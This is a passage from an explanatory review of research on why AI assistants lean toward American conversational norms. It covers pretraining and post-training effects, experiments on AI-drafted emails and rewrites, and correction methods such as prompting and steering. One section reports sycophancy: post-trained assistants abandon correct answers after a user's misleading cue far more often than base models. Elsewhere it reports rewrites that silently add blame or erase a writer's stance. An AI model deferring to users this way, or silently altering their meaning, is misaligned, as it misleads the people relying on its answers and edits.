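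Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing a dataset. On average, models with different bases were 12% farther apart than models with the same base, while models trained on different datasets were 4% farther apart than models trained on the same one. But the groups overlap heavily in both cases. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by dataset scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

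Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning can mislead about where a bias comes from. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, the two base models scored near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, which on its own would point to the fine-tuning data as the cause. But when the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. An American manner that first appears in the finished assistant could likewise depend on something the base model had already learned.

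The experiment can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. The fine-tuning was fairly light too, since Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000.

### Changing the pretraining text

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the text itself in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

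In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining. It then changed little, even during post-training. To connect this to the corpus, the researchers calculated how strongly pairs of words go together:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*p*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear together than chance predicts. If two words each appear in 1% of passages, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.02%, twice as often, their PMI is log 2. Where the corpus linked a group more strongly with the stereotyped word, the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps. This is good, though correlational, evidence that models pick up associations from their training text.

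Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that other researchers had pretrained on different recipes, with the rest of the training fixed. The effects were modest and inconsistent. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. On one benchmark, filtering for quality raised the overall score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. The comparison used one run per recipe, and ten runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random seeds spanned 3.9 points on the same benchmark, so some of the apparent effects could be chance.

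These recipes varied the sources and filtering of largely English text. None replaced American conversations with those of another community, so the small effects don't show that such a change would make little difference to a model's conversational norms.

### Country choices after post-training

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, reached a different conclusion about when the skew arises. They asked eight assistants questions such as "What values shape family life?" in 24 languages without naming a place, and told them to choose one. The assistants mostly chose a country where the prompt language is official. When they chose other countries, five assistants chose Japan most often, two chose the United States most often, and one chose the two equally often.

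The researchers then compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They scored how evenly each model spread its answers over countries, from 0 (every answer names the same country) to 1 (perfectly even). For OLMo, they could also test the model after supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which it imitates example dialogues.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final assistant |
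|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | not tested | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | not tested | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.77 | not tested | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | not tested | 0.71 |

Most models became more concentrated on the United States and Japan during post-training, and in OLMo most of the change came from training on example dialogues. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that evenness fell in every model, but it rose slightly in Gemma 2 9B. The evenness score may also exaggerate the fall. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing entropy, a measure of spread, by the logarithm of the number of countries mentioned. Most assistants mentioned more countries than their base models, which would lower the score for the same entropy. If the score follows that convention,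 the entropy for Gemma 2 27B was 0.77 × ln 80 = 3.37 before post-training and 0.73 × ln 154 = 3.68 after it, so its answers became more spread out. By the same calculation, Mistral's entropy still fell, from 3.65 to 3.20.

Post-training can also strengthen a tendency without being its source. Suppose a base model accepts an offer of coffee 90% of the time and politely declines 10% of the time. If post-training only made the model more decisive, the effect would resemble squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1:

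0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99

The assistant would now accept almost every time, even though it had not been trained on any more American conversations. The United States was already prominent in the base models' answers, so part of the concentration could have arisen this way. The tendency would then come from pretraining, and post-training would make it more visible, which also fits the belief-bias results.

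### Evidence closer to conversational manner

Post-training is likely to change a model's manners more than its stereotypes, because example dialogues teach the model how to answer a person who asks for help, and raters judge those answers. Stereotypes are probably more like vocabulary. A model can learn to associate two words from almost any text, and it can keep that association after post-training without ever writing the offensive sentence.

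*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It measures how closely a model's replies match the user's style of English. For informal writing, the score fell from 0.413 in the base model to 0.009 after training on preference data, and it also fell in all 12 other model families tested. Replies to formal requests still matched the user's formality to some extent at every stage, so post-training seems to make replies more standard without making them all formal. But the base model already matched prestigious varieties of English more closely than others, so here too both stages contribute to the skew.

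Deference to the user also seems to depend heavily on post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that "C is the answer". They counted how often the models switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Across seven kinds of cue, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the assistant version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed a similar contrast. Choosing a letter is far from having a conversation, but deferring to someone else's opinion is social behavior, unlike most of the cognitive biases.

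The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched more often than its assistant (5,580 times against about 3,680). Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference, but they could not test it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises the same concern that other recent base models may have learned from chatbot output. If so, a base model's style may partly reflect the preferences of an earlier assistant's raters, and comparing the model with its own post-trained version will understate the effect of post-training.

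No published experiment appears to have varied only the pretraining text and measured the effect on a model's politeness or directness. The idea that skewed pretraining text causes the skew in models' conversational norms is therefore plausible but untested.

### Other possible causes

Raters' tastes are one candidate. American spellings are more common in chat and preference data than in most pretraining corpora, but spelling says little about which replies raters rewarded. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B on a preference dataset that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten in African American English. They then measured which personality traits the model associated with speakers of that dialect:

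score = average of log [*p*(trait | African American English) ÷ *p*(trait | Standard American English)]

With tweets matched for meaning, scores rose by an average of 0.16 after training on the rewritten data and 0.18 after training on the original. The overall pattern of associations hardly changed. But rewriting the replies didn't change which ones the original raters had chosen, so the experiment tested the effect of the data's dialect but not of the raters' preferences.

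Translated example dialogues are another possible source of the skew, and their effect should appear during supervised fine-tuning. The OLMo results fit that timing, but they can't support this explanation because the test was in English, which doesn't require translated dialogues.

Developers' rules may also matter. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree on them. Claude's answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. One person who gave the most tolerant answer to every question would also fall outside a range of national averages, so this result is less remarkable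 than it sounds.

Pourdavood also had Claude give advice on related dilemmas and used an LLM judge to classify how direct the advice was. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family, but in only 9% of those about economic values. Telling Claude that the user was writing from Egypt or Sweden made little difference to how direct it was.

These results are consistent with an influence from Anthropic's constitution, which at that time included principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response, but they don't establish one. Pourdavood found that removing the system prompt hardly changed the answers, but removing it doesn't undo the effects of training on the constitution. Pourdavood acknowledges that pretraining and human feedback could also explain the profile. Claude Sonnet 4 also predates the 79-page constitution of January 2026, described in Abiri's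 *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), so the findings may not apply to models trained on the newer document. A better test would train the same base model on different constitutions. One could be the Danish constitution outlined in *Living constitutions* (2026), which is built on Danish, Nordic and European law and traditions.

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) argues that GPT's internal representations lean towards English norms because English dominated its training, but the study does not test this. If a model handles a Japanese request in much the same way as its English equivalent, it may lose track of the relationship that the Japanese verb endings expressed. This would be one way for a skewed corpus to cause skewed manners, so the explanation is compatible with the one based on text but competes with those based on raters and rules.

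Training on more text in a language may not be enough to fix the skew. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compares models' answers with survey data in four languages and finds no consistent relationship between how well a model handles a language and how closely it matches local values. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) offer one reason why seeing words more often can fail to help a model. They asked models to pick out names of people, places and dishes from short texts. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 96% of Western place names but only 81% of Arab ones. In English, it found nearly all of both.

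Rarity explains only part of the gap. Models did badly on names that appear fewer than ten times in a large web corpus, but also on Arab names that appear more than a million times. Many of these common names are also ordinary words, such as *makloube*, a dish whose name also means "flipped". On frequent Arab place names with more than one meaning, even the largest models barely reached 70% accuracy, while most models reached nearly 90% on other frequent Arab place names. Persian and Urdu words in Arabic script cause further confusion.

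Tokenization seems to make this worse. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole, so the model often receives the same single token for both meanings and has to tell them apart from context. Models did worst on names that formed one token, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on these names than models with medium-sized vocabularies.

Naous and Xu tested names, not manners, and they compared finished models, so their results are also correlational. But polite phrases, like names, can have more than one meaning. In Nigerian English, "sorry" can express sympathy, and in text it looks identical to an apology. A model trained on thousands of Nigerian examples could still treat the word as an apology if its training data also contained millions of apologies.

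### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would change whose conversations a model learns from while keeping the language the same. Persian would suit it because taarof is well documented and differs clearly from American practice. Researchers would build two pretraining corpora with equal amounts of Persian on the same subjects, one with Iranian conversations and the other with American conversations translated into Persian. Machine translation can sound stiff, so the researchers would also translate the Iranian conversations into English and back, then check that the ritual refusals survived.

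They would pretrain models on each corpus using several random seeds, keeping the architecture, tokenizer and English text the same. They would then post-train each base model in two ways, once with Iranian dialogues and raters and once with translated American dialogues and American raters. The developer's written rules would stay the same throughout. Iranians and Americans would respond to the same scenes as the models, and the researchers would calculate each model's skew, which is how much closer its replies are to the Americans' than to the Iranians'. These invented results show what they might find.

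| Pretraining conversations | American post-training | Iranian post-training |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Iranian | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Changing the pretraining conversations lowers the skew by 0.3 in both columns, and changing the post-training lowers it by 0.4 in both rows, so both cause part of the skew, and post-training causes slightly more. The remaining 0.2 must come from something the experiment held fixed, such as the developer's rules or the much larger body of English text. Further runs could change those one at a time. If changing the pretraining conversations made a difference only with American post-training, the Iranian dialogues and raters would be enough to override the effect of those conversations.

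The models would have to be large enough to hold a conversation. Researchers can afford to pretrain many models with a billion parameters, but even the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 handles taarof poorly, so a smaller model might fail the scenes regardless of its training data. Continuing the pretraining of a larger open model would cost less than pretraining one from scratch, but that model would already have learned some conversational norms from its original corpus.

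## Experiments on people who write with AI help

When people accept a model's wording for an email, the recipient may read the model's manner as the sender's own. Researchers have tested how much this changes people's writing by offering them whole drafts to edit or suggestions as they type. Other researchers have had models rewrite finished texts and counted what the rewrites removed.

### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

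In an experiment from September 2026, Sakai and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails to a boss, in their own language. One asked for leave at short notice to attend a friend's wedding, one objected to a change in how a project collects data, and one turned down extra work. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could press a button for a ready-made draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was low-context and the other high-context. The high-context draft of the leave request contains five apologies, and the low-context draft contains none.

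The researchers counted politeness markers per 100 words and subtracted each person's score on the unaided email. The table also gives the share of words in the final email that came from the draft.

| | Low-context draft | High-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: change in markers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Japanese: share from the draft | 87% | 90% |
| Americans: change in markers | −0.53 | +4.90 |
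| Americans: share from the draft | 95% | 94% |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts are most disruptive when they clash with the writer's own culture. The shifts are indeed largest there, but they would be even if people treated every draft in exactly the same way. If a share *k* of the words comes from a draft with score *D*, and the writer adds the rest in a personal style with score *O*, the final email scores *kD* + (1 − *k*)*O*. Subtracting *O* gives the shift:

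shift = *k* × (*D* − *O*)

Suppose everyone takes 90% of their words from the draft, and the low-context draft scores 5 while the high-context draft scores 10. These numbers and the writers' own scores in the table are invented.

| | Own score | Email with low-context draft | Shift | Email with high-context draft | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese writer | 9.5 | 5.45 | −4.05 | 9.95 | +0.45 |
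| American writer | 5.5 | 5.05 | −0.45 | 9.55 | +4.05 |

Although neither writer found the clashing draft more persuasive, it produces a shift nine times as large as the matching one because the writer started further away from it.

The formula also predicts that each extra marker in someone's unaided email lowers the shift by *k*, which averaged about 0.91. Sakai and colleagues estimated the drop at 0.93 using a statistical model. The match doesn't prove the formula, because one email is a noisy measure of a person's style, and noise would also push the estimate towards 1.

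The test for a cultural difference doesn't separate the two explanations either. Americans' scores differed by 4.90 + 0.53 = 5.43 between the two drafts, and Japanese participants' scores by 3.70 + 0.23 = 3.93. The reported effect of 1.50 is the difference between these, so it shows only that the choice of draft mattered more for the Americans. If clashing drafts had extra influence, people should have kept more of them than of matching ones. But Japanese participants kept slightly less of the clashing draft, and Americans kept about the same amount of both.

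The experiment shows that people will send an email in an unfamiliar style when a tool drafts it for them. One American who wrote to object thanked the boss "for your hard work" and apologised for the inconvenience, in almost the same words as the draft. But these results cover only the participants who asked for both drafts, 97% of the Japanese and 64% of the Americans. Some of the others said they wanted to write what they really felt.

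### Would an ordinary tool have the same effect?

The drafts were more extreme than those most people would get. For each type of email, the researchers had three models write drafts for three possible scenes, from prompts in English and in Japanese. They picked the scene with the widest gap in scores and used its highest- and lowest-scoring drafts. This gave the best chance of finding an effect, but the experiment can't show that ordinary tools push people towards American norms.

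All the low-context drafts came from English prompts and all the high-context ones from Japanese prompts, so Japanese participants read the low-context drafts in translation. A Japanese employee who asked for a draft in Japanese would usually get a different kind of draft. Across all 54 candidate drafts, Japanese prompts produced an average of 10.48 markers per 100 words and English prompts 7.75. The averages also varied by model. GPT-5.5's Japanese-prompted drafts averaged 8.08, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's English-prompted ones (8.02). These differences fit the view that a model's manner changes with the language, and they suggest that the risk to Japanese writers varies by product.

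### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

An earlier experiment used a model's ordinary suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Participants described a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote to a boss asking for two weeks' leave. As they typed, just over half saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey, each up to ten words long, which they could accept by pressing a key.

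The suggestions made both groups faster. Indians took about 180 seconds per text instead of 278, and Americans took 161 instead of 232. Indians took 53% of their text from the model, and Americans took 42%. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 149 people, in which the gap was wider, with 44% for Indians and 18% for Americans.

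To measure convergence, Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then compared the lists. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity also rose within each country, so part of the convergence came from both groups writing more like the model.

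With AI help, Indians' writing moved towards Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' writing moved towards Indians' unaided writing by only 0.12. This is some evidence of an American slant, but both effects are small, and Indians would move further towards almost any model because they accepted more of its words. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance is itself part of how people in different countries use AI. That is a fair point about the total effect on Indian writing, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the suggestions being American.

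Some of the change was in what people wrote about. The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was pizza or sushi. Indians who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Their writing lost cultural detail, but we can learn little from this about politeness.

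The leave request is closer to a test of conversational norms. A classifier could tell Indian emails from American ones 82.9% of the time when people wrote unaided, and 60% of the time when they had suggestions. The assisted group had 36 Indians and 29 Americans, so a program that always answered "Indian" would have scored 55%, which means the classifier could barely tell the assisted emails apart. Grammar correction doesn't seem to be the reason, since a grammar checker found no significant fall in errors in the Indian texts.

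Two groups' writing can become indistinguishable without either group sounding American. Common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which could come from an office letter template anywhere. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, where everyone had suggestions, most people who asked for leave gave a vague reason, such as a "family emergency", and only 16% gave a specific one. Americans in Beebe's study of refusals tended to give specific reasons. Asking for leave is a different speech act from refusing, and people may be vague when they have to invent an excuse, but the emails don't sound obviously American.

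### Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

People also ask models to improve text they have already written. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, use the term "cultural ghosting" for rewrites that keep a text's meaning but remove signs of where the writer comes from. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles and had five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrite each one using three different prompts. They checked the 22,350 outputs for 108 expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, such as "do the needful" and *lah*.

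On average, the rewrites lost 10.26% of these markers. This figure makes the loss look much smaller than it was. When the prompt asked for "more professional" and grammatical text, the models removed 1,657 of a possible 3,120 markers, or 53.1%. The explanation seems to be that most of the texts had nothing to lose. They contained only 624 markers in all, and 539 of them were American texts included for comparison. If texts without markers count as having lost 0%, the average of 11.56% for this prompt implies that only about 22% of the texts contained any:

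0.1156 ÷ 0.531 = 0.22

For someone who writes "kindly" and wants to know whether a model will keep it, 53.1% is the more useful figure, but it averages over different kinds of marker. The models removed 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary, 56.3% of distinctive grammar and 71.5% of expressions that convey politeness or social position. For example, they changed "Respected sir" to "Hello" and "Kindly do X" to "Please do X".

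The first change alters how the writer addresses a superior. The second may matter less, because "please" is also polite, though Navneet and colleagues argue that "kindly" conveys respect for rank in Indian English. They judged the results with automatic checks, including using a language model to detect whether the markers had survived, rather than with readers from India, Singapore or Nigeria. These checks can't show whether an Indian manager would notice the difference.

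The study's list also contains no American expressions. A model asked to make a text professional would probably delete "hey guys" too, and because the study didn't count such losses, it can't show that Indian or Nigerian politeness is lost more than American informality. Some deletions are what the user requested, such as changing "discuss about" to "discuss". Larger commercial models might also behave differently, since even among these five the average loss ranged from 3.5% to 20.5%.

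How much of a writer's own phrasing a rewrite removes depends partly on how extensive the rewrite is. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) describes an essay by a Hindi speaker who repeatedly opens sentences with "As we know", which presents a claim as shared knowledge. Grammar correction left the phrase in, but a fuller rewrite used it less. However, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models changed the meaning of essays even when told to edit only the grammar.

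### Could AI drafts damage working relationships?

Agarwal and colleagues warn that Western-biased suggestions may make emails too direct and informal for a boss who expects deference. None of these experiments tested this, because no boss read the emails. The warning only partly fits the evidence on models' manner. The phrase "I hope this email finds you well" is not informal, and models writing Bangla erred mostly by being too formal.

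The danger is more plausible when a Japanese employee sends a blunt draft. Sakai and colleagues suggest that apologizing too little hurts a writer more in Japan than apologizing too much does in the United States, which would explain why Japanese participants edited the low-context draft more. But only 49% of the Japanese participants said the high-context draft felt more natural, while 19% chose the low-context draft and 23% found the two equally natural. Among Americans, 30% chose the low-context draft, 22% chose the high-context one, and 40% had no preference. Many writers therefore saw no problem with a draft that the researchers had classed as foreign to them.

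These are the senders' opinions, but the recipients' opinions matter more. A better test would give Japanese managers a mix of assisted and unaided emails, without saying which were which, and ask how they would feel about working with each sender.

A change of tone could also hide the writer's message. In Abdulhai and colleagues' user study, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. If an employee's email objecting to a boss's plan became neutral in the same way, the boss might not realise that the employee disagreed.

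### Are styles converging outside experiments?

The general argument that AI makes writing more alike has some experimental support. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies of diversity compare text written entirely by models with text written entirely by people. Those studies can't show what happens when people edit, reject or add to a model's suggestions.

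Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, looked for convergence in published work. They trained a model to use the abstract of a scientific paper to predict which of eight native languages or varieties its author speaks, then tested it on papers from three periods. Its accuracy was 72.8% for papers up to 2015, 65.0% for 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% for 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop is statistically significant. Most of the measured convergence therefore came before ChatGPT could have had much influence, around when machine translation improved sharply. Changes in research topics may also have contributed.

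Assistants could still make the abstracts much harder to tell apart. When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the share that the classifier identified correctly fell from 73% to 48%. For British authors it fell from 56% to 11%, while for Americans it rose from 70% to 77%. This looks like movement towards American English, but in the published papers, French, German and Italian authors' use of articles such as "the" fell towards the lower levels once typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano interpret this as movement towards a style that models tend to produce, not towards native English.

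These results concern abstracts, which contain no requests or refusals, and the researchers inferred each author's language from the author's name and workplace. The results show that an assistant can erase traces of a writer's background, but they don't show that politeness is converging in everyday correspondence.

### Will later models learn from the altered text?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a feedback loop in which models favour common patterns, people pick them up, and human writing becomes less varied. Agarwal and colleagues add that the altered text becomes training data for the next models, which make the same suggestions more strongly.

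Whether the loss compounds depends on people's own habits. Suppose 40% of new Indian office letters go through a rewrite that removes 53% of their politeness markers. The total number of markers falls by 0.4 × 0.53 = 21%. If neither people's unaided style nor the models change, the total stays at 79% of its old level, because every new letter starts from the same style. If people start to write like the letters they receive, each round removes another 21% of what remains, leaving 0.79³ = 49% after three rounds. The experiments can't show which is more likely, since each participant wrote for only one session.

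Emails also reach training data less directly than essays do, because most emails never appear on public web pages. Model-written text enters training more directly through the examples that developers already use in post-training. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which training on model-written text reduced the variety of a model's output. This loop is not inevitable, because developers can choose which text they train on.

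People may also avoid a model's style once they recognise it. In Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues' *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a discussion among scholars of world Englishes, the doctoral researcher Esther Airemionkhale describes replacing "delve" and "underscore" so that reviewers won't think a machine wrote her work. The journalist Alex Hern linked ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to African workers who rated its answers, and warned that African English would now sound like AI. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) finds no support for the link in a large collection of news, where "delve" is most frequent in several Asian Englishes, not in Nigerian or Ghanaian English. Nigerian writers could still be suspected of using AI because of words they have always used.

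### Norms change, and some writers want the dominant register

One reply to these worries is that conversational norms have always changed. Sakai and colleagues accept this, and describe culture as something people continually reshape by writing to one another. A Japanese office that came to apologise less would not necessarily be worse off, and its younger staff might be relieved. The objection to AI drafts therefore has to be about how the change happens. Colleagues who gradually drop a polite phrase can see how others react and bring it back, but a few companies' models could make the same change in millions of emails at once, without anyone in the community having wanted it.

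Another reply is that many people use these tools because they want to sound like the dominant group. *Patterns and Purposes* (2025) examined declarations of AI use in academic journals and found that 112 of 135 (83%) came from non-native speakers of English. The sample doesn't show how many non-native authors submitted papers without AI, but the high share is what one would expect. An editor may reject a paper for its English, and a client may judge an email the same way. In the discussion that Ugwuanyi convened, Iker Erdocia says that AI can particularly help multilingual and early-career researchers who lack other support, though he is agnostic about claims that it makes publishing more democratic.

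This is a strong argument against making every assistant preserve local markers by default. A Nigerian applying for a job in Chicago may be glad to lose "Respected sir". But the argument depends on writers having a choice, and at present their options are unequal. Christian Mair, another contributor to the discussion, reports that models asked for Nigerian or Jamaican English produce text full of Nigerian Pidgin or Jamaican Creole instead of the standard English that educated Nigerians and Jamaicans write. Someone who wants a polished letter in Nigerian Standard English may therefore have to choose between American English and an exaggerated imitation of Nigerian English.

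Writers also have to notice what a tool is changing. Before some participants wrote, Gao and colleagues showed them a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions about values. The share of their text that came from the model fell from 36% to 24%, though two other versions of this warning had no clear effect. The chart covered topics such as religion and family, not manners. A tool could instead mark each greeting, apology or honorific it had removed and let the writer restore it. Researchers could also use these choices to learn which changes people want.

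## Attempts at correction: prompts, fine-tuning and different training data

The easiest way to change a model's manner is to ask for a different one in the prompt, which takes a sentence or two per message. Fine-tuning a finished model takes hundreds or thousands of examples. Changing the pretraining text can require training the model again from scratch.

### Telling the model who will read the message

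*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* tested three prompts on five emails that American employees of a large technology company wrote as if to a supervisor. The employees asked for a deadline extension, declined an out-of-hours event, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending wrong data and gave thanks for an approved proposal. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, translated each email into Japanese. The plain prompt contained only a request for a translation. The audience-targeted prompt described the sender as an American subordinate and the recipient as a Japanese supervisor, and specified a polite, respectful tone. The instructional prompt added a paragraph on Japanese business etiquette, covering job titles, opening and closing formulas, honorifics, apologies and the avoidance of direct refusals.

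A native speaker of Japanese coded the translations with a scheme by Dániel Kádár and Juliane House, who had worked on the CCSARP. The table shows how often some features appeared across the five emails. The rows for softening and intensifying forms combine counts from several of the study's categories.

| Feature | English originals | Plain | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
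| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Softening forms | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Intensifying forms | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Apology before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Formality changed the most. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added *-san* or *-sama*. With the audience-targeted prompt, it switched to surnames. With the instructional prompt, it used job titles and signed with the writer's full name, so first names reappear in the last column.

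Mitigation changed more in kind than in amount. The English writers softened their messages with phrases like "I believe", while the Japanese versions used humble verb forms and self-criticism. The intensifying forms mostly strengthened apologies and thanks. In the extension request, the instructional prompt produced a reference to "my failure to check properly". The American writer had only mentioned an outdated dashboard, so the translation made the writer accept blame for the delay. This may be polite in a Japanese office, but it adds a claim about fault that a writer who can't read Japanese wouldn't know about.

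Directness hardly changed, although the instructional prompt described Japanese communication as often indirect. Each set of emails contained only four to six statements that the coder could rate for directness, so a small shift would have been hard to detect. A translator also has little freedom to make a request less direct, because turning an explicit request for two more days into a hint might leave the supervisor unaware of it.

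Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated how well each translation's politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 for the audience-targeted one and 5.83 for the instructional one. Naming the audience accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The further gain from the etiquette paragraph was small and could be due to chance. Readers' willingness to do what the email asked rose from 5.41 with the plain prompt to 5.64 with the instructional one. The improvements were modest, partly because readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate. The study had no emails written by Japanese employees for the same situations, so it can't show how close any version came to what they would have written.

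The researchers expect a brief description of the reader to work only for languages and cultures that are well represented in the training data, because the model must already know the norm. The user must also realise that the norm differs. An assistant that remembered its users and their correspondents could supply this context itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that such memory will help models adapt to a user's norms but finds little evidence so far.

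### When a country label produces a stereotype

Researchers have also told models which country to represent, a method called cultural prompting. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with national survey data on values. When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the answers closer to its survey data for 71% to 81% of countries. It made the match worse for some of the others, as *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) points out in arguing that prompts don't reliably give a model a coherent cultural outlook. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren and Cook, 2026) used software to search for better prompts, which often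 beat handwritten ones. But both prompting trials measured values, and a model's answers can match a country's average opinion on divorce while its emails still sound foreign there.

Naming a country can also make a model's output more stereotyped. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with or without a line such as "I live in Turkey". Adding the line made the stories more alike in all five models tested, and an LLM judge rated them more stereotypical.

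As an alternative, Veselovsky and colleagues changed the model's internal state directly, which researchers call steering. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts that named the user's country, did the same for matching prompts that did not, and subtracted:

*v* = average with the country − average without it

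While the model wrote its answer, the researchers added a multiple of *v* to its activations at one layer. The table shows averages over five countries for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each localisation question had an American answer and a local one, and the questions covered topics such as common names and cities. For the United States, the local answer was the American one.

| | No country named | Country named | Steering |
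|---|---|---|---|
| Local answer chosen | 59% | 89% | 73% |
| Similarity between stories | 0.331 | 0.372 | 0.338 |

Steering achieved nearly half the improvement in local answers with less than a fifth of the increase in similarity. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also reports that LLM judges usually preferred steered answers to prompted ones, for faithfulness to the culture and for including less obvious details. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users of a commercial assistant can't do it.

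Neither experiment tested manners, but the same risk of stereotyping applies. A model playing a stereotypical Iranian would decline every offer, including the traditional tea that a CEO should accept from an employee. Any test of a correction therefore has to include situations where ritual refusal is out of place.

### Preserving politeness in translation

A translation prompt can also include examples of how native speakers write. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, developed a way of choosing them called RASTA. To translate a polite English message into Japanese, it works as follows:

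1. It turns texts into lists of numbers that represent their content and style.
2. It averages these lists for polite messages written by Japanese speakers, and separately for polite English messages that a model has translated into Japanese.
3. It subtracts the second average from the first. The difference represents what translation tends to get wrong.
4. It adds this difference to the numbers for the new message and finds the five native Japanese messages closest to the result.
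5. It puts those five messages in the prompt as examples.

To test the method, the researchers trained a politeness scorer for each language on native speakers' ratings. They scored the originals and the translations with the scorer for each text's language, then correlated the two sets of scores. The table gives the results for GPT-4 by target language. The middle column shows results for a detailed prompt that asked the model to preserve the style.

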